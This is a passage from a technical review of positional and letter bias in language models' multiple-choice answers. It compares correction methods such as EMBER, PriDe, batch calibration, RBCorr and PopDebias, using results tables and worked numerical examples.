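*Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks* (Jiao, Huang and Zhang, 2026) tries to exploit the preference instead of removing it. A separate network, EMBER, reads the question and options and chooses an order in which the language model is likely to answer correctly. The language model then answers the reordered question, and the software converts its letter back to the original order. The language model does not change, and EMBER has only 2.36 million parameters, about 0.03% as many as a 7-billion-parameter model.

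EMBER represents each option by a vector that carries no information about its place in the list. It then builds a feature for every possible order by comparing options in pairs. With four options, the feature is

feature(order) = λ × D(first, last) + λ² × D(second, third)

where D is a learned comparison and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Further layers process these features, and EMBER picks the order with the highest final value. Training uses questions with known answers and rewards orders that lead the language model to the right one. A second term in the loss keeps the final values apart, because a tie would let the printed order decide.

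The table gives accuracy in percent without and with EMBER, after training on 70% of the MMLU questions or on the ARC-Challenge training set.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2 → 57.4 | 61.2 → 64.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.7 → 34.8 | 40.2 → 46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.1 → 39.5 | 43.3 → 47.8 |
| Falcon 7B | 24.8 → 33.2 | 34.8 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 45.5 → 50.1 | 54.4 → 57.4 |
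| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3 → 56.9 | 63.1 → 64.8 |

Jiao and colleagues also report worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, EMBER raised it from 42.8% to 64.6%, the same as ordinary accuracy with EMBER. The two are equal because EMBER chooses the same order however the options were printed, so the model always gets the same prompt. Dividing by a fixed prior cannot guarantee this equality. Sorting the options alphabetically would also make the two accuracies equal, without any training.

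The case for EMBER therefore depends on its higher ordinary accuracy, some of which may come from EMBER answering the questions itself. For Llama 2 7B on science and mathematics questions, it moved correct answers towards the letters where the model performs best. To do this, it must identify correct options at least slightly better than chance. This may not matter to a developer who only wants more right answers, but an evaluator would be measuring EMBER and the language model together.

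EMBER also needs labelled questions and must be trained separately for each language model. It computes a feature for every possible order of the options, so the work grows quickly with the number of options, and eight options have 40,320 orders.

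## Whether the preference attaches to the letter, the place or the wording

Prior correction and reordering can work even if we don't know whether the model prefers a letter or a place. The cause matters more for preventing the bias. A list without letters should help if models prefer letters, but not if they prefer places. If models prefer something in the text of the options, neither relabelling nor reordering will remove that preference.

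In 2023, Zheng and colleagues attributed the preference mainly to the option's letter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed it to the option's place in the list, combined with the model's uncertainty between its leading options. Later work also attributes it to features of the option text, such as how famous a name is.

### Shuffling the letters and removing them

Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a place. In the first, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every place, so a preference for a place no longer favours any one letter. In the second, they removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option, so the model could prefer a place but not a letter. The table gives results for gpt-3.5-turbo.

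| Prompt | MMLU RStd | MMLU accuracy | ARC RStd | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A to D | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling barely changed RStd on MMLU and removing the letters nearly eliminated it, as expected if the preference attached to the letter. With about 3,500 questions per letter, sampling error alone would produce an RStd of about 0.6, so the remaining 1.0 suggests at most a small consistent preference for one place. The ARC results are weaker evidence, because sampling error alone would produce an RStd of about 1.7 on that much smaller test.

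Both tests change more than they are meant to. A list labelled B, D, A, C is unusual, and accuracy fell by three to four points, so the model may have had trouble connecting options with letters. This could create new errors that happen to favour some letters, which would hide a fall in RStd. Removing the letters also changes the form of the answer, because gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out a whole option instead of one letter. For open models, the researchers used cloze scoring adjusted for length, with the options still listed in the prompt.

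RStd fell for most of the 20 models when the letters were removed, but by very different amounts. The table shows RStd with and then without letters, for prompts that contain no worked examples.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| vicuna-v1.3-7B | 5.3 → 1.9 | 8.6 → 3.1 | 8.3 → 0.9 |
| llama-30B | 8.5 → 7.0 | 4.6 → 5.3 | 11.2 → 7.6 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 8.2 → 6.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 8.2 → 8.8 |
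| falcon-40B | 6.7 → 6.1 | 6.8 → 6.4 | 15.9 → 6.0 |
| llama-2-13B | 7.5 → 9.6 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 5.8 |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 → 4.9 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 7.3 → 4.9 |

For llama-2-13B, the bias grew on two of the three tests when the letters were removed, by more than sampling error can explain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model's letter and place preferences had partly cancelled, so removing the letters exposed the place preference. The new scoring method could also have introduced its own bias. The model's accuracy on ARC fell from 62.9% to 53.0% as well, so the two prompts clearly differed in more than the letters.

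They advise against removing the letters as a remedy because they say it usually lowers accuracy. Their results support this only for prompts without worked examples. With five examples, removing the letters raised accuracy on MMLU for 14 of the 20 models and raised average accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 4.0 points.

Models also show a place preference without letters when they write questions. When Tang and colleagues asked models for four candidate answers without letters, the correct answer moved towards the first place. The researchers suggest that letters help models spread correct answers across the four places.

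### Moving the letters and the options separately

Wei and colleagues kept the letters and moved one thing at a time. Starting from the standard prompt, they made three changes:

1. They reversed the letters and left the option texts in place, so that the moons question would begin "D. Jupiter" and end "A. Neptune".
2. They reversed the list but kept each text with its letter, so that it would begin "D. Neptune" and end "A. Jupiter".
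3. They reversed the texts under letters that still ran from A to D, which changes both the letter and the place of each text.

For each change, they counted how often the model chose different content. Winogrande, which has only two options per question, separates the explanations most clearly. The first two rows of the table show what a model would do if it ignored the content. The other rows give the percentage of answers that changed for chat models from 2023.

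| Model | Letters reversed | Texts and letters reversed together | Texts reversed under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same letter | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always the same place | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100 |
| PaLM 2 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |

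The smallest Llama 2 model's preference followed the place almost perfectly, while the two larger models' preferences followed the letter. All three scored about as well as guessing, so these are their default preferences when the content does not help. Models from one family can therefore have different kinds of preference, and there may be no general answer to whether the preference attaches to the letter or the place.

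PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to an option's place than to its letter in 17 of 18 cases across all six tests. On MMLU, for example, reversing the letters changed 24.2% of GPT-3.5's answers, while moving the options along with their letters changed 31.0%. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models were more sensitive to the letter in 9 of 12 cases, mostly by small margins.

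These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that gpt-3.5-turbo has a letter preference and almost no place preference, because RStd and the share of changed answers measure different things. If a model favoured the first place on half of the questions and the last place on the other half, moving the options would change many answers but leave accuracy even across the places. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had proposed this kind of question-dependent preference. The two studies also used different versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. In both of the separating tests, one of the two prompts had letters running from D to A, which could itself have affected the models' answers.

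### Writing a letter or writing the option

Removing the letters also changes the form of the answer, but changing the two separately can test whether this matters. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did this with NonsenseQA, which has 1,000 questions made of random words. Each question has four options, also made of random words, and one is arbitrarily marked correct. Nobody can answer these questions from their content, so accuracy above 25% has to come from something else.

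Researchers marked the options with letters or with identical dashes, and asked for either a letter or the full text of an option. Each prompt included five worked examples. When they moved the correct option to a given place in the test questions, they also moved it to that place in the examples, so a model that copied this pattern would be right every time.

| Options marked with | Answer given as | Accuracy of the 13 models |
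|---|---|---|
| Letters | Letter | No model averaged below 40%, and some exceeded 95% |
| Dashes | Letter | Lower, with some placements near 25%, but still high for several models |
| Letters | Full text | Six models averaged close to 25% |
| Dashes | Full text | Eight models averaged about 25% |

In Nowak and colleagues' tests, asking for the full text of the answer lowered accuracy more than replacing the letters with dashes. Some of the fall in RStd that Zheng and colleagues observed could therefore come from asking for text instead of a letter, and not from the missing letters. This evidence is indirect, because gpt-3.5-turbo saw no worked examples in Zheng and colleagues' test, while Nowak and colleagues measured mainly how readily models copy examples. Some models did so explicitly. For example, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred in its written reasoning to the answers to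 the earlier questions.

When dashes replace the option letters and answers are written out in full, the answers in the five examples share only their place in the list. Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS still scored well above 25%, so they must have picked up on the place.

On real questions, Nowak and colleagues compared the two extremes, options labelled with letters and answered by letter, and options marked with dashes and answered in full text. They measured how much the variance of accuracy changed between the two formats as the correct answer moved between positions. On GPQA, where they left the worked examples unchanged, dashes and full text lowered the variance in 9 of 13 models but roughly tripled it for Qwen3-14B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, the average variance hardly changed. On CommonsenseQA, with full-text answers throughout, accuracy was steadier with identical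 marks than with letters, numbers or other distinct marks. The labels therefore have some effect even when the model does not have to produce one.

### Uncertainty between leading options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka could not read probabilities from GPT-4 or InstructGPT, so their evidence for uncertainty is indirect. Tests with more errors had larger gaps between the best and worst option orders. More than 60% of the questions that were sensitive to order in GPT-4 were also sensitive in InstructGPT. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure is weak evidence without the rate for questions on which order made no difference, since a model might answer yes to nearly everything.

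With five options, GPT-4's bias toward the option it ranked first was strongest when that option was at A and its second-ranked option was at E. For InstructGPT, the opposite arrangement had the strongest effect. Moving only these two options between their most and least helpful positions reproduced 63% of GPT-4's gap between best and worst orders on CommonsenseQA and 42% on the logic puzzles. Putting the two next to each other near the front of the list weakened the bias.

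Zheng and colleagues object that these experiments never separate place from letter. A preference for letters that falls steadily from A to E would explain GPT-4's pattern as well as a preference for places would.

The uncertainty part of the conjecture has better support. Ok and colleagues found that a small gap between the top two options predicts which questions flip (median AUC 0.85). The AUC was 0.91 on the tests where a model was most accurate and 0.78 where it was least accurate. The gap also distinguished flipping questions better from those a model always got right (0.88) than from those on which it kept one wrong answer (0.70). Across all combinations of model and test, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95).

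The prediction could be partly circular, because the gap comes from the model's answer in the original order, which also helps decide whether the question counts as a flip. For questions with at least three options, excluding that answer lowered the median AUC from 0.87 to 0.82, so the gap still predicts what happens in the other orders.

It still does not show that uncertainty causes flips. The gap is measured after any preference has already affected the output. In the moons example, the extra 0.7 on A gives Jupiter 0.52 and Saturn 0.39 in the original order. Swapping the two gives Saturn 0.69 and Jupiter 0.23. Apart from the extra 0.7, the model scores the planets the same in both orders, but the gap is much wider in the second. A third factor could also produce both the small gap and the flip. An unfamiliar subject, for instance, might leave the options close together and make the model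 rely more on their places. Ok and colleagues only analysed the outputs and did not change how uncertain the models were.

An experiment on image questions comes closer to a causal test. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models to match a picture, such as one of a yellow-headed blackbird, with one of four descriptions. They kept the picture and the right description the same and drew the wrong ones from unrelated categories, other birds or the most similar species. They also labelled the options both A to D and D to A.

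The models chose evenly among the options when the wrong ones were easy to reject, and became more biased as the wrong options grew more similar to the right one, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues did not measure uncertainty separately from the similarity of the option texts. On the hardest questions about birds, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as it should have, whether A came first or last, so its preference attached to the letter. InternVL2.5-8B leaned only slightly towards A. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed a mixture of letter and place preferences, and chose D far too often when D came first.

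### Popular wrong answers

A model may also prefer an option for what it says, even when the option is wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models favor famous names. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici.

Their benchmark, PopMCQ, keeps each question and its right answer but changes the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers per question, and every option has a popularity score from 0 to 1 based on Wikipedia page views. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

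| Wrong options | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| Three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 45.5 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.3 | 34.8 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 44.9 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The paper's headline result is that models choose popular wrong answers 66% of the time when every wrong option is more popular than the right one. The figure comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MuSiQue and counts choices from the more popular half of the list. That model was wrong on 68.9% of these questions, almost the same rate as with random wrong options. For the other three models in the table, the share of popular choices was also about three or four points below the share of errors. If ties in popularity often put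 all three wrong options in the upper half, the 66% mostly measures how often the model was wrong.

The strong negative correlation between popularity and correctness in this version (−0.89 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite) is also weak evidence. The right answer is always the least popular option, so any model that makes mistakes would show such a correlation.

Accuracy is a better test, but the results are unclear. One very popular wrong option with two of medium popularity lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points in all four models, but three very popular ones did not have the same effect across the models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to reject because they have little to do with the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy did fall with the three most popular options, from 65.1% to 58.7%. But the paper also reports that it chose from the popular half of the list 50.5% of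 the time. Those choices should all be wrong, yet the two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the figures or definitions must be mistaken.

If models do favour famous names, a letter prior cannot remove the preference. The observed probability would then have three parts:

observed probability ∝ letter prior × popularity factor × belief

The popularity factor moves with the name when the tester rotates the options. Every letter holds every name once, so both this factor and the belief cancel out of PriDe's estimate of the letter prior. Dividing by that prior therefore does not remove the popularity factor. On the version with three popular wrong options, PriDe changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.5 and +0.9 points.

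PopDebias, the method that Abdallah and colleagues propose, instead estimates how strongly popularity is misleading the model on each question. A small regression model predicts how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer. It uses the popularity scores of the options and the model's confidence, and it learns from a sample of questions with known answers. The prediction, b, sets how much weight popular options lose:

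new score = probability × [1 − b × popularity / highest popularity in the list]

Suppose the model gives Marguerite of Valois 0.50 and Marie de' Medici 0.40 (invented numbers), and b is 0.4. Their popularity scores are 1.00 and 0.356, so their new scores are 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 and 0.40 × 0.86 = 0.34. Marie de' Medici, the right answer, now has the higher score. A last step moves all the probabilities towards an even split, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the answer.

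On the version of MuSiQue in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, PopDebias raised the accuracy of four models by 21 to 34 points. However, always choosing the least popular option would answer every question in that version correctly, and the regression model can learn this rule if the sample of known answers comes from the same version. When the right answer was the most popular option, the average gain was 2.2 points.

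### Possible origins in training data

Zheng and colleagues doubt that models prefer a letter only because it is correct more often in the training text, since the favoured letter varies so much within a model family. Wei and colleagues found a large difference between two Llama 2 chat models on ARC, where A was right on 22.6% of questions. The 7-billion-parameter model chose A 57.4% of the time and the 13-billion-parameter model 1.4%. Zheng and colleagues speculate that the preference depends on the content and order of the training data together with the model's size and training settings.

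A preference for famous names can be explained more directly, because those names appear more often in text. Abdallah and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the models' familiarity with the names. Neither group tested the explanation directly by training models on altered data.

### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could separate letter from place by rotating them independently. With four options, combining the four rotations of the texts with the four rotations of the letters gives 16 prompts, in which every text appears once under each letter in each place. Averaging the logarithm of A's probability over the 16 prompts cancels the effects of place and text, leaving the preference for the letter A. Averaging by place instead isolates the preference for each place. If letter and place interact, as they seem to in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the two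 sets of averages will not reproduce the 16 results.

Lists with letters out of order are unusual, so the experimenter should repeat the test with symbols that have no natural order. The model should also answer each prompt twice, once with a symbol and once with the full text of the option. If a preference for a symbol disappears when the model writes out the option, the preference arises when the model produces the symbol, not when it reads the list.

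To test popularity, the experimenter would replace one wrong option with another that people judge equally plausible but that is much more or less famous, and change nothing else. To test uncertainty, the experimenter could add a sentence of evidence to the prompt that makes the right answer clearer without mentioning any option's letter or place. If uncertainty lets a fixed preference decide the answer, this sentence should reduce the number of flips while the letter and place preferences, measured in logits, stay the same. If those preferences shrink too, uncertainty affects their strength as well as how often they decide the answer.

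## Whether one correction fits every question, dataset and prompt

Prior correction takes little compute because a tester can estimate a model's preference on a few questions and reuse the estimate on thousands of others. Reusing the estimate works only if the preference stays roughly the same. Zheng and colleagues found that the preference carries over between subject areas, while Bhatt and Ivanova concluded that a tester needs a new estimate for every model, dataset and prompt.

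### Evidence that a preference carries over

Zheng and colleagues found that models tended to favour the same letters on different tests. When given no worked examples, llama-30B favoured A and B throughout, and gpt-3.5-turbo favoured C and B. They then tested whether a correction would transfer among five sets of four-option questions: ARC-Challenge and the four subject groups of MMLU (STEM, social science, humanities and other). They estimated a PriDe prior from 5% of one set and used it to correct the answers in another. On average over 20 models, priors from other sets still reduced the bias. Accuracy could fall slightly when the sets were very different, for example when a prior from STEM or humanities questions corrected answers on ARC. Some individual models may also have become more biased, since even a prior from the same test had increased the bias of llama-2-70B.

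Ok and colleagues checked whether a prior estimated from 5% of a test's questions matched where the changing answers fell on the other 95%. The 5% sample was only about 27 questions on their MMLU subset and 11 on the smallest test. On four-option tests, the median cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.87, where 1 means that they favour the same letters in the same proportions and 0 means no relation. The similarity fell to −0.10 when the researchers permuted the letters of the prior. A small sample is therefore usually enough to find which letters a model favours on the rest of the same test.

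Adila and colleagues tested whether SteerFair's directions transfer between two sets of yes-or-no questions about images, VGR (the caption test described earlier) and MME (which is scored in points rather than percentages). Each cell in the table gives accuracy or score, followed by its spread across the two wordings. The last column compares how much the spread fell with a direction borrowed from the other test to how much it fell with the test's own direction.

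| Model and test | No steering | Own direction | Borrowed direction | Share of fall kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, VGR | 71.0 / 0.126 | 71.5 / 0.054 | 73.2 / 0.015 | 154% |
| LLaVA, MME | 1,333 / 65.4 | 1,334 / 2.7 | 1,306 / 56.5 | 14% |
| IDEFICS, VGR | 52.6 / 0.151 | 52.1 / 0.060 | 52.8 / 0.144 | 8% |
| IDEFICS, MME | 1,045 / 49.9 | 1,036 / 2.4 | 1,061 / 11.4 | 81% |
| InstructBLIP, VGR | 51.4 / 0.242 | 50.3 / 0.006 | 50.1 / 0.212 | 13% |
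| InstructBLIP, MME | 1,176 / 15.1 | 1,186 / 15.0 | 844 / 54.8 | Spread rose |

Adila and colleagues conclude that the directions generalise, and the borrowed direction reduced the spread in five of the six cases. In three of those five, however, it kept less than a sixth of the benefit. InstructBLIP got much worse on MME, where its own direction had not helped either.

### Evidence that it does not

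RBCorr's correction is one number per label, so it is easy to apply elsewhere. Bhatt and Ivanova tested corrections on a different dataset, model or prompt, changing one at a time. They moved corrections only between datasets with the same type of question and between models of the same family. The prompts contained the question alone, the question and a one-line instruction, or the question, the instruction and two worked examples. The researchers calculated each correction from 500 questions and repeated the procedure with 100 random samples.

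They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the fall in bias and the gain in accuracy that the target's own correction achieved. The last two columns of the table average over all transfers, successful or not. A negative fall means the bias grew.

| What changed | Transfers | Successful | Change in accuracy (points) | Fall in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 | 0.025 |
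| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 | −0.030 |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 | −0.014 |

A correction taken from another dataset still helped a little on average, but one taken from another model or prompt left accuracy unchanged and made the bias worse.

The effect of transferring a correction between two settings also depended on the direction of transfer. This can happen when the bias is stronger in one setting than in the other. Suppose a model prefers "No" by 1.0 logits on one dataset and by 0.1 on another. Subtracting 1.0 from the "No" logit on the second dataset turns a mild preference for "No" into a preference of 0.9 for "Yes". Subtracting 0.1 on the first dataset reduces the preference for "No" only slightly, to 0.9. Borrowing a correction from a strongly biased setting is therefore riskier than borrowing one from a mildly biased setting.

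### How far the results conflict

The two groups agree on models and prompts. Models favour different letters even within one family, and Zheng and colleagues never proposed sharing a prior between them. They also found that worked examples can change which letter a model favours. For example, llama-30B avoided C without examples and favoured it with five. The style of the labels also mattered. Writing them as (A) to (D) raised gpt-3.5-turbo's RStd on MMLU from 5.5 to 8.1, and using the numbers 1 to 4 lowered it to 3.8.

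The disagreement is therefore about datasets, and part of it comes from the different types of question used. Zheng and colleagues used only lettered questions, where the letter A has no meaning of its own. Bhatt and Ivanova also used yes-or-no questions, where a model may have reasons to find "No" more plausible in one subject than in another. Given their 12 models, ten datasets and three prompts, 432 of their 912 dataset transfers must have been between groups of MMLU subjects, 432 between yes-or-no datasets and 48 between entailment datasets. Bhatt and Ivanova report a single success rate for all 912, so it is unclear how often a correction transferred between MMLU groups, the case that Zheng and colleagues tested.

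The 80% criterion also works poorly on MMLU, where there was almost no benefit to keep. RBCorr lowered the accuracy of the two small Llama 3.1 models in five of eight cases, and its largest gain was 0.3 points. If a target's own correction gains 0.2 points, a borrowed one must gain at least 0.16 to pass. The difference is one question in 2,500, so a failure is weak evidence about whether the preference was stable. Zheng and colleagues used a much easier test, checking only whether the borrowed prior still reduced bias. The choice of standard also matters for SteerFair, since only two of its six transfers kept 80% of the fall in spread.

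The estimators also differ. PriDe cancels the effect of the option contents within each question, but RBCorr averages over different questions, so its estimate can change with the dataset even if the model's preference doesn't. Suppose a model always adds 0.5 logits to "Yes". In one dataset, the evidence favours "Yes" by 3 logits when "Yes" is correct and "No" by 1 logit when "No" is correct. Over a balanced sample, RBCorr's estimate is 0.5 + (3 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If another dataset reverses these strengths, the estimate is −0.5. Applying both estimators to the same MMLU groups and reporting the remaining bias would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

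The number of options can also change which position a model prefers. When Jeong and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to pick from lists of random strings, it tended to choose the first of four but the fourth or fifth of five. In other models, the preferred position stays the same and only the strength of the preference changes. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, divides a model's accuracy at its worst answer position by its accuracy at its best, so that 1 means no bias. Two small InternVL models preferred the first position on every dataset, but their ratio was at least 0.85 with two options and as low as 0.56 with three or four. LLaVA models always preferred the first position, with ratios between 0.33 and 0.67. A correction estimated on one set of questions and applied to another would push such a model in the right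 direction, but possibly by the wrong amount.

Ok and colleagues measured the harm from a bad prior by dividing the option probabilities by a prior that had the right values assigned to the wrong letters. They also tested the correct and misassigned priors at half strength, raising each to the power 0.5. The table gives average changes across models and tests.

| Prior and strength | Accuracy (points) | Skew |
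|---|---|---|
| Estimated, full | +0.47 | −36% |
| Estimated, half | +0.40 | −27% |
| Wrong letters, full | −0.58 | +34% |
| Wrong letters, half | −0.17 | +14% |

Applying the correction at half strength kept about 85% of the accuracy gain from a good prior and caused less than a third of the loss from a bad one. Half strength therefore seems sensible for a tester who has to borrow a prior and cannot check it.

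### Why one prior cannot fix every question

A prior can fail on individual questions even when it comes from the same model, test and prompt. Jiao and colleagues, who developed EMBER, call a model permutation equivariant if reordering the options only reorders its probabilities, so that each option's content keeps the same probability in every position. They state as a theorem that if a model lacks this property, neither contextual calibration nor dividing by PriDe's prior can provide it.

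Two invented questions with two options each show the problem. On question 1, the model has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. On question 2, the prior is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. In both cases the model's belief is 0.6 for the correct content and 0.4 for the wrong one. Multiplying prior by belief and rescaling gives these probabilities:

| Question | Content under A | Observed A | Observed B | Answer |
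|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.86 | 0.14 | Correct |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.73 | 0.27 | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | 0.27 | 0.73 | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.14 | 0.86 | Correct |

PriDe recovers both priors exactly, but then averages them to 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Dividing by these equal values changes neither answer, so both still flip when the options swap places. The usual bias scores would not show this. Skew and balanced RStd are both zero because the model answers A and B equally often and its accuracy is 50% whether the correct content is under A or B.

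No other fixed prior would work either. For each question, multiply the odds of A over B in one order by the same odds in the other. The beliefs cancel, because each content stands under A once and under B once, and only the square of the prior odds remains:

question 1: 6 × 2.67 = 16 = 4²

question 2: 0.375 × 0.167 = 1/16 = (1/4)²

In an equivariant model, the product is 1. Dividing by a fixed prior with odds r divides the product by r², so r would have to be 4 for question 1 and 1/4 for question 2. If only the answers had to agree, and not the exact probabilities, r could be between 2.67 and 6 for question 1 and between 0.167 and 0.375 for question 2. These ranges don't overlap, so no single r works for both questions.

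Jiao and colleagues state the theorem too strongly. If the prior were 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B on every question, dividing by it would recover the same beliefs in every order, as in the earlier example with X and Y. The correction would therefore make a non-equivariant model equivariant. The theorem's conclusion follows only if we also assume that the preference varies between questions or with the order of the options.

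Real models seem to meet this condition, but the theorem doesn't estimate how much it matters. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B with PriDe answered 62.5% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly in the printed order and 56.0% correctly in every order. It therefore answered 6.5% of the questions correctly as printed but incorrectly in at least one other order.

Liusie and colleagues also distinguish an uneven average across the letters from changes on individual questions. Their method uses one fixed multiplier per letter, which targets only the average, and most of the sensitivity to order remained on four-option tests. This would be expected if the preferences on different questions partly cancel out, as in the invented example.

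Estimating a separate prior for each question would require running every rotation of it, and the tester could then simply average the results. Alternatively, the tester could run each question once and predict the correction from the question's features, as Abdallah and colleagues do with a regression for famous names. A similar regression for letter preferences could be trained on PriDe's priors for individual questions, which need no answer key, but it would work only if those priors follow a pattern.

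### How many questions, and how often

The methods need different amounts of data:

| Method | Sample reported as sufficient | Answer key for the sample | Extra runs per sampled question with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | About 10 questions | No | 0 |
| RBCorr | About 100 questions | Yes | 0 |
| PriDe | 2% of the test | No | 3 |

For PriDe, 2% is about 280 questions on MMLU but 23 on ARC-Challenge. Zhou and colleagues got the figure for batch calibration by varying the size of the unlabelled sample in their tests. Ten questions can be too few because the correct answers in such a small sample are often unevenly spread.

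Suppose a model has no preference between options A and B, and gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on each question in a batch of ten. If A is correct on seven, its average probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. On a later question where the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, dividing each probability by that option's average changes the answer from A to B, because 0.60/0.62 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.38 = 1.05. If A and B are equally likely to be correct on each question, about a third of all batches of ten will be split at least as unevenly as seven to three. With 100 questions, a similar share of batches will be split at least as unevenly as 55 to 45, but a 55–45 split moves the average only to 0.53.

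A larger batch doesn't help if the labels are unevenly distributed across the whole test. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) describes a related method and gives the assumption of evenly distributed labels as the method's main limitation. With two labels, this method also moves a single threshold, so the model only has to rank the examples well. But the right threshold depends on how common each label is, which is hard to estimate well from a few labelled examples and an unlabelled test.

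With lettered questions, the tester can avoid this problem by shuffling the options at random, which gives every letter the same chance of being correct, whatever the original answer key. In their version of batch calibration, Ok and colleagues average over all rotations of the sampled questions' options, so each letter is correct exactly equally often. Neither approach works for "yes" and "no" or "positive" and "negative", where the label is itself the answer. For these, the tester needs a balanced sample with known answers, as in RBCorr.

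The running average that Zhou and colleagues propose has a further weakness when the questions change, because it weights every batch equally, however old. If 50 batches from one dataset precede 50 from another, the final estimate is halfway between the model's option preferences on the two datasets. Restarting the average whenever the dataset, model or prompt changes avoids this mixing.

Zheng and colleagues recommend updating PriDe's prior when the tester can foresee a change of subject. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues went further when they compared PriDe with their own training method, estimating a new prior for each dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that a working system could store one correction for each prompt and type of question.

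On a benchmark, there is little reason to reuse a correction estimated on other data, since estimating a new PriDe prior from 100 four-option questions takes only 300 extra runs. Reuse is more tempting when a system receives single questions from unknown sources and has no batch from which to estimate a prior. If the answer matters enough, the system can ask that question with its options in several orders, which requires no assumption about other questions.

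## How the remedies compare when tested side by side

Papers that propose a remedy usually test it on their own choice of models, prompts and questions, so a gain of three points in one paper and five in another does not show which method is better. There is now a large comparison of output corrections on identical questions. There is much less evidence on internal interventions, and part of that comparison has to be mathematical.

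### Output methods on identical questions

Ok and colleagues applied each output method to the same stored letter probabilities from 41 models. They used only the ten of their 12 benchmarks that have at least three options, because reversing two options is the same as rotating them. They estimated each prior from 5% of a test's questions, without the answer key, and scored every method on the other 95%. The reversal product multiplies each answer's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order.

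In the table, the changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means over combinations of model and benchmark. "Rank changes" is the share of model pairs whose order by accuracy differs between rotations. "Stable wrong" is the share of questions on which a model chooses the same wrong content in every rotation.

| Method | Flip rate | Skew | Placement range (points) | Rank changes | Accuracy (points) | Stable wrong (points) |
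|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| PriDe, then batch calibration | −1% | −42% | 7.7 | 15.8% | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
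| Batch calibration, then reversal product | −43% | −46% | 4.6 | 10.5% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

The three single methods perform similarly on placement range, where the reversal product does not clearly beat batch calibration. PriDe and the reversal product also did equally well on balanced RStd, both lowering it from 6.4 to 3.6 points. But the reversal product was the only method that made answers change less often, and the only one that made the ranking of models steadier.

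Although PriDe's flip rate is listed as "no change", on average 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. With the reversal product, 15.9% stopped and 0.9% started. PriDe mainly changed how the answers to flipping questions were distributed across the letters. Before any correction, 34.9% of those answers were the letter that the prior favoured most, and PriDe lowered this to 22.8%.

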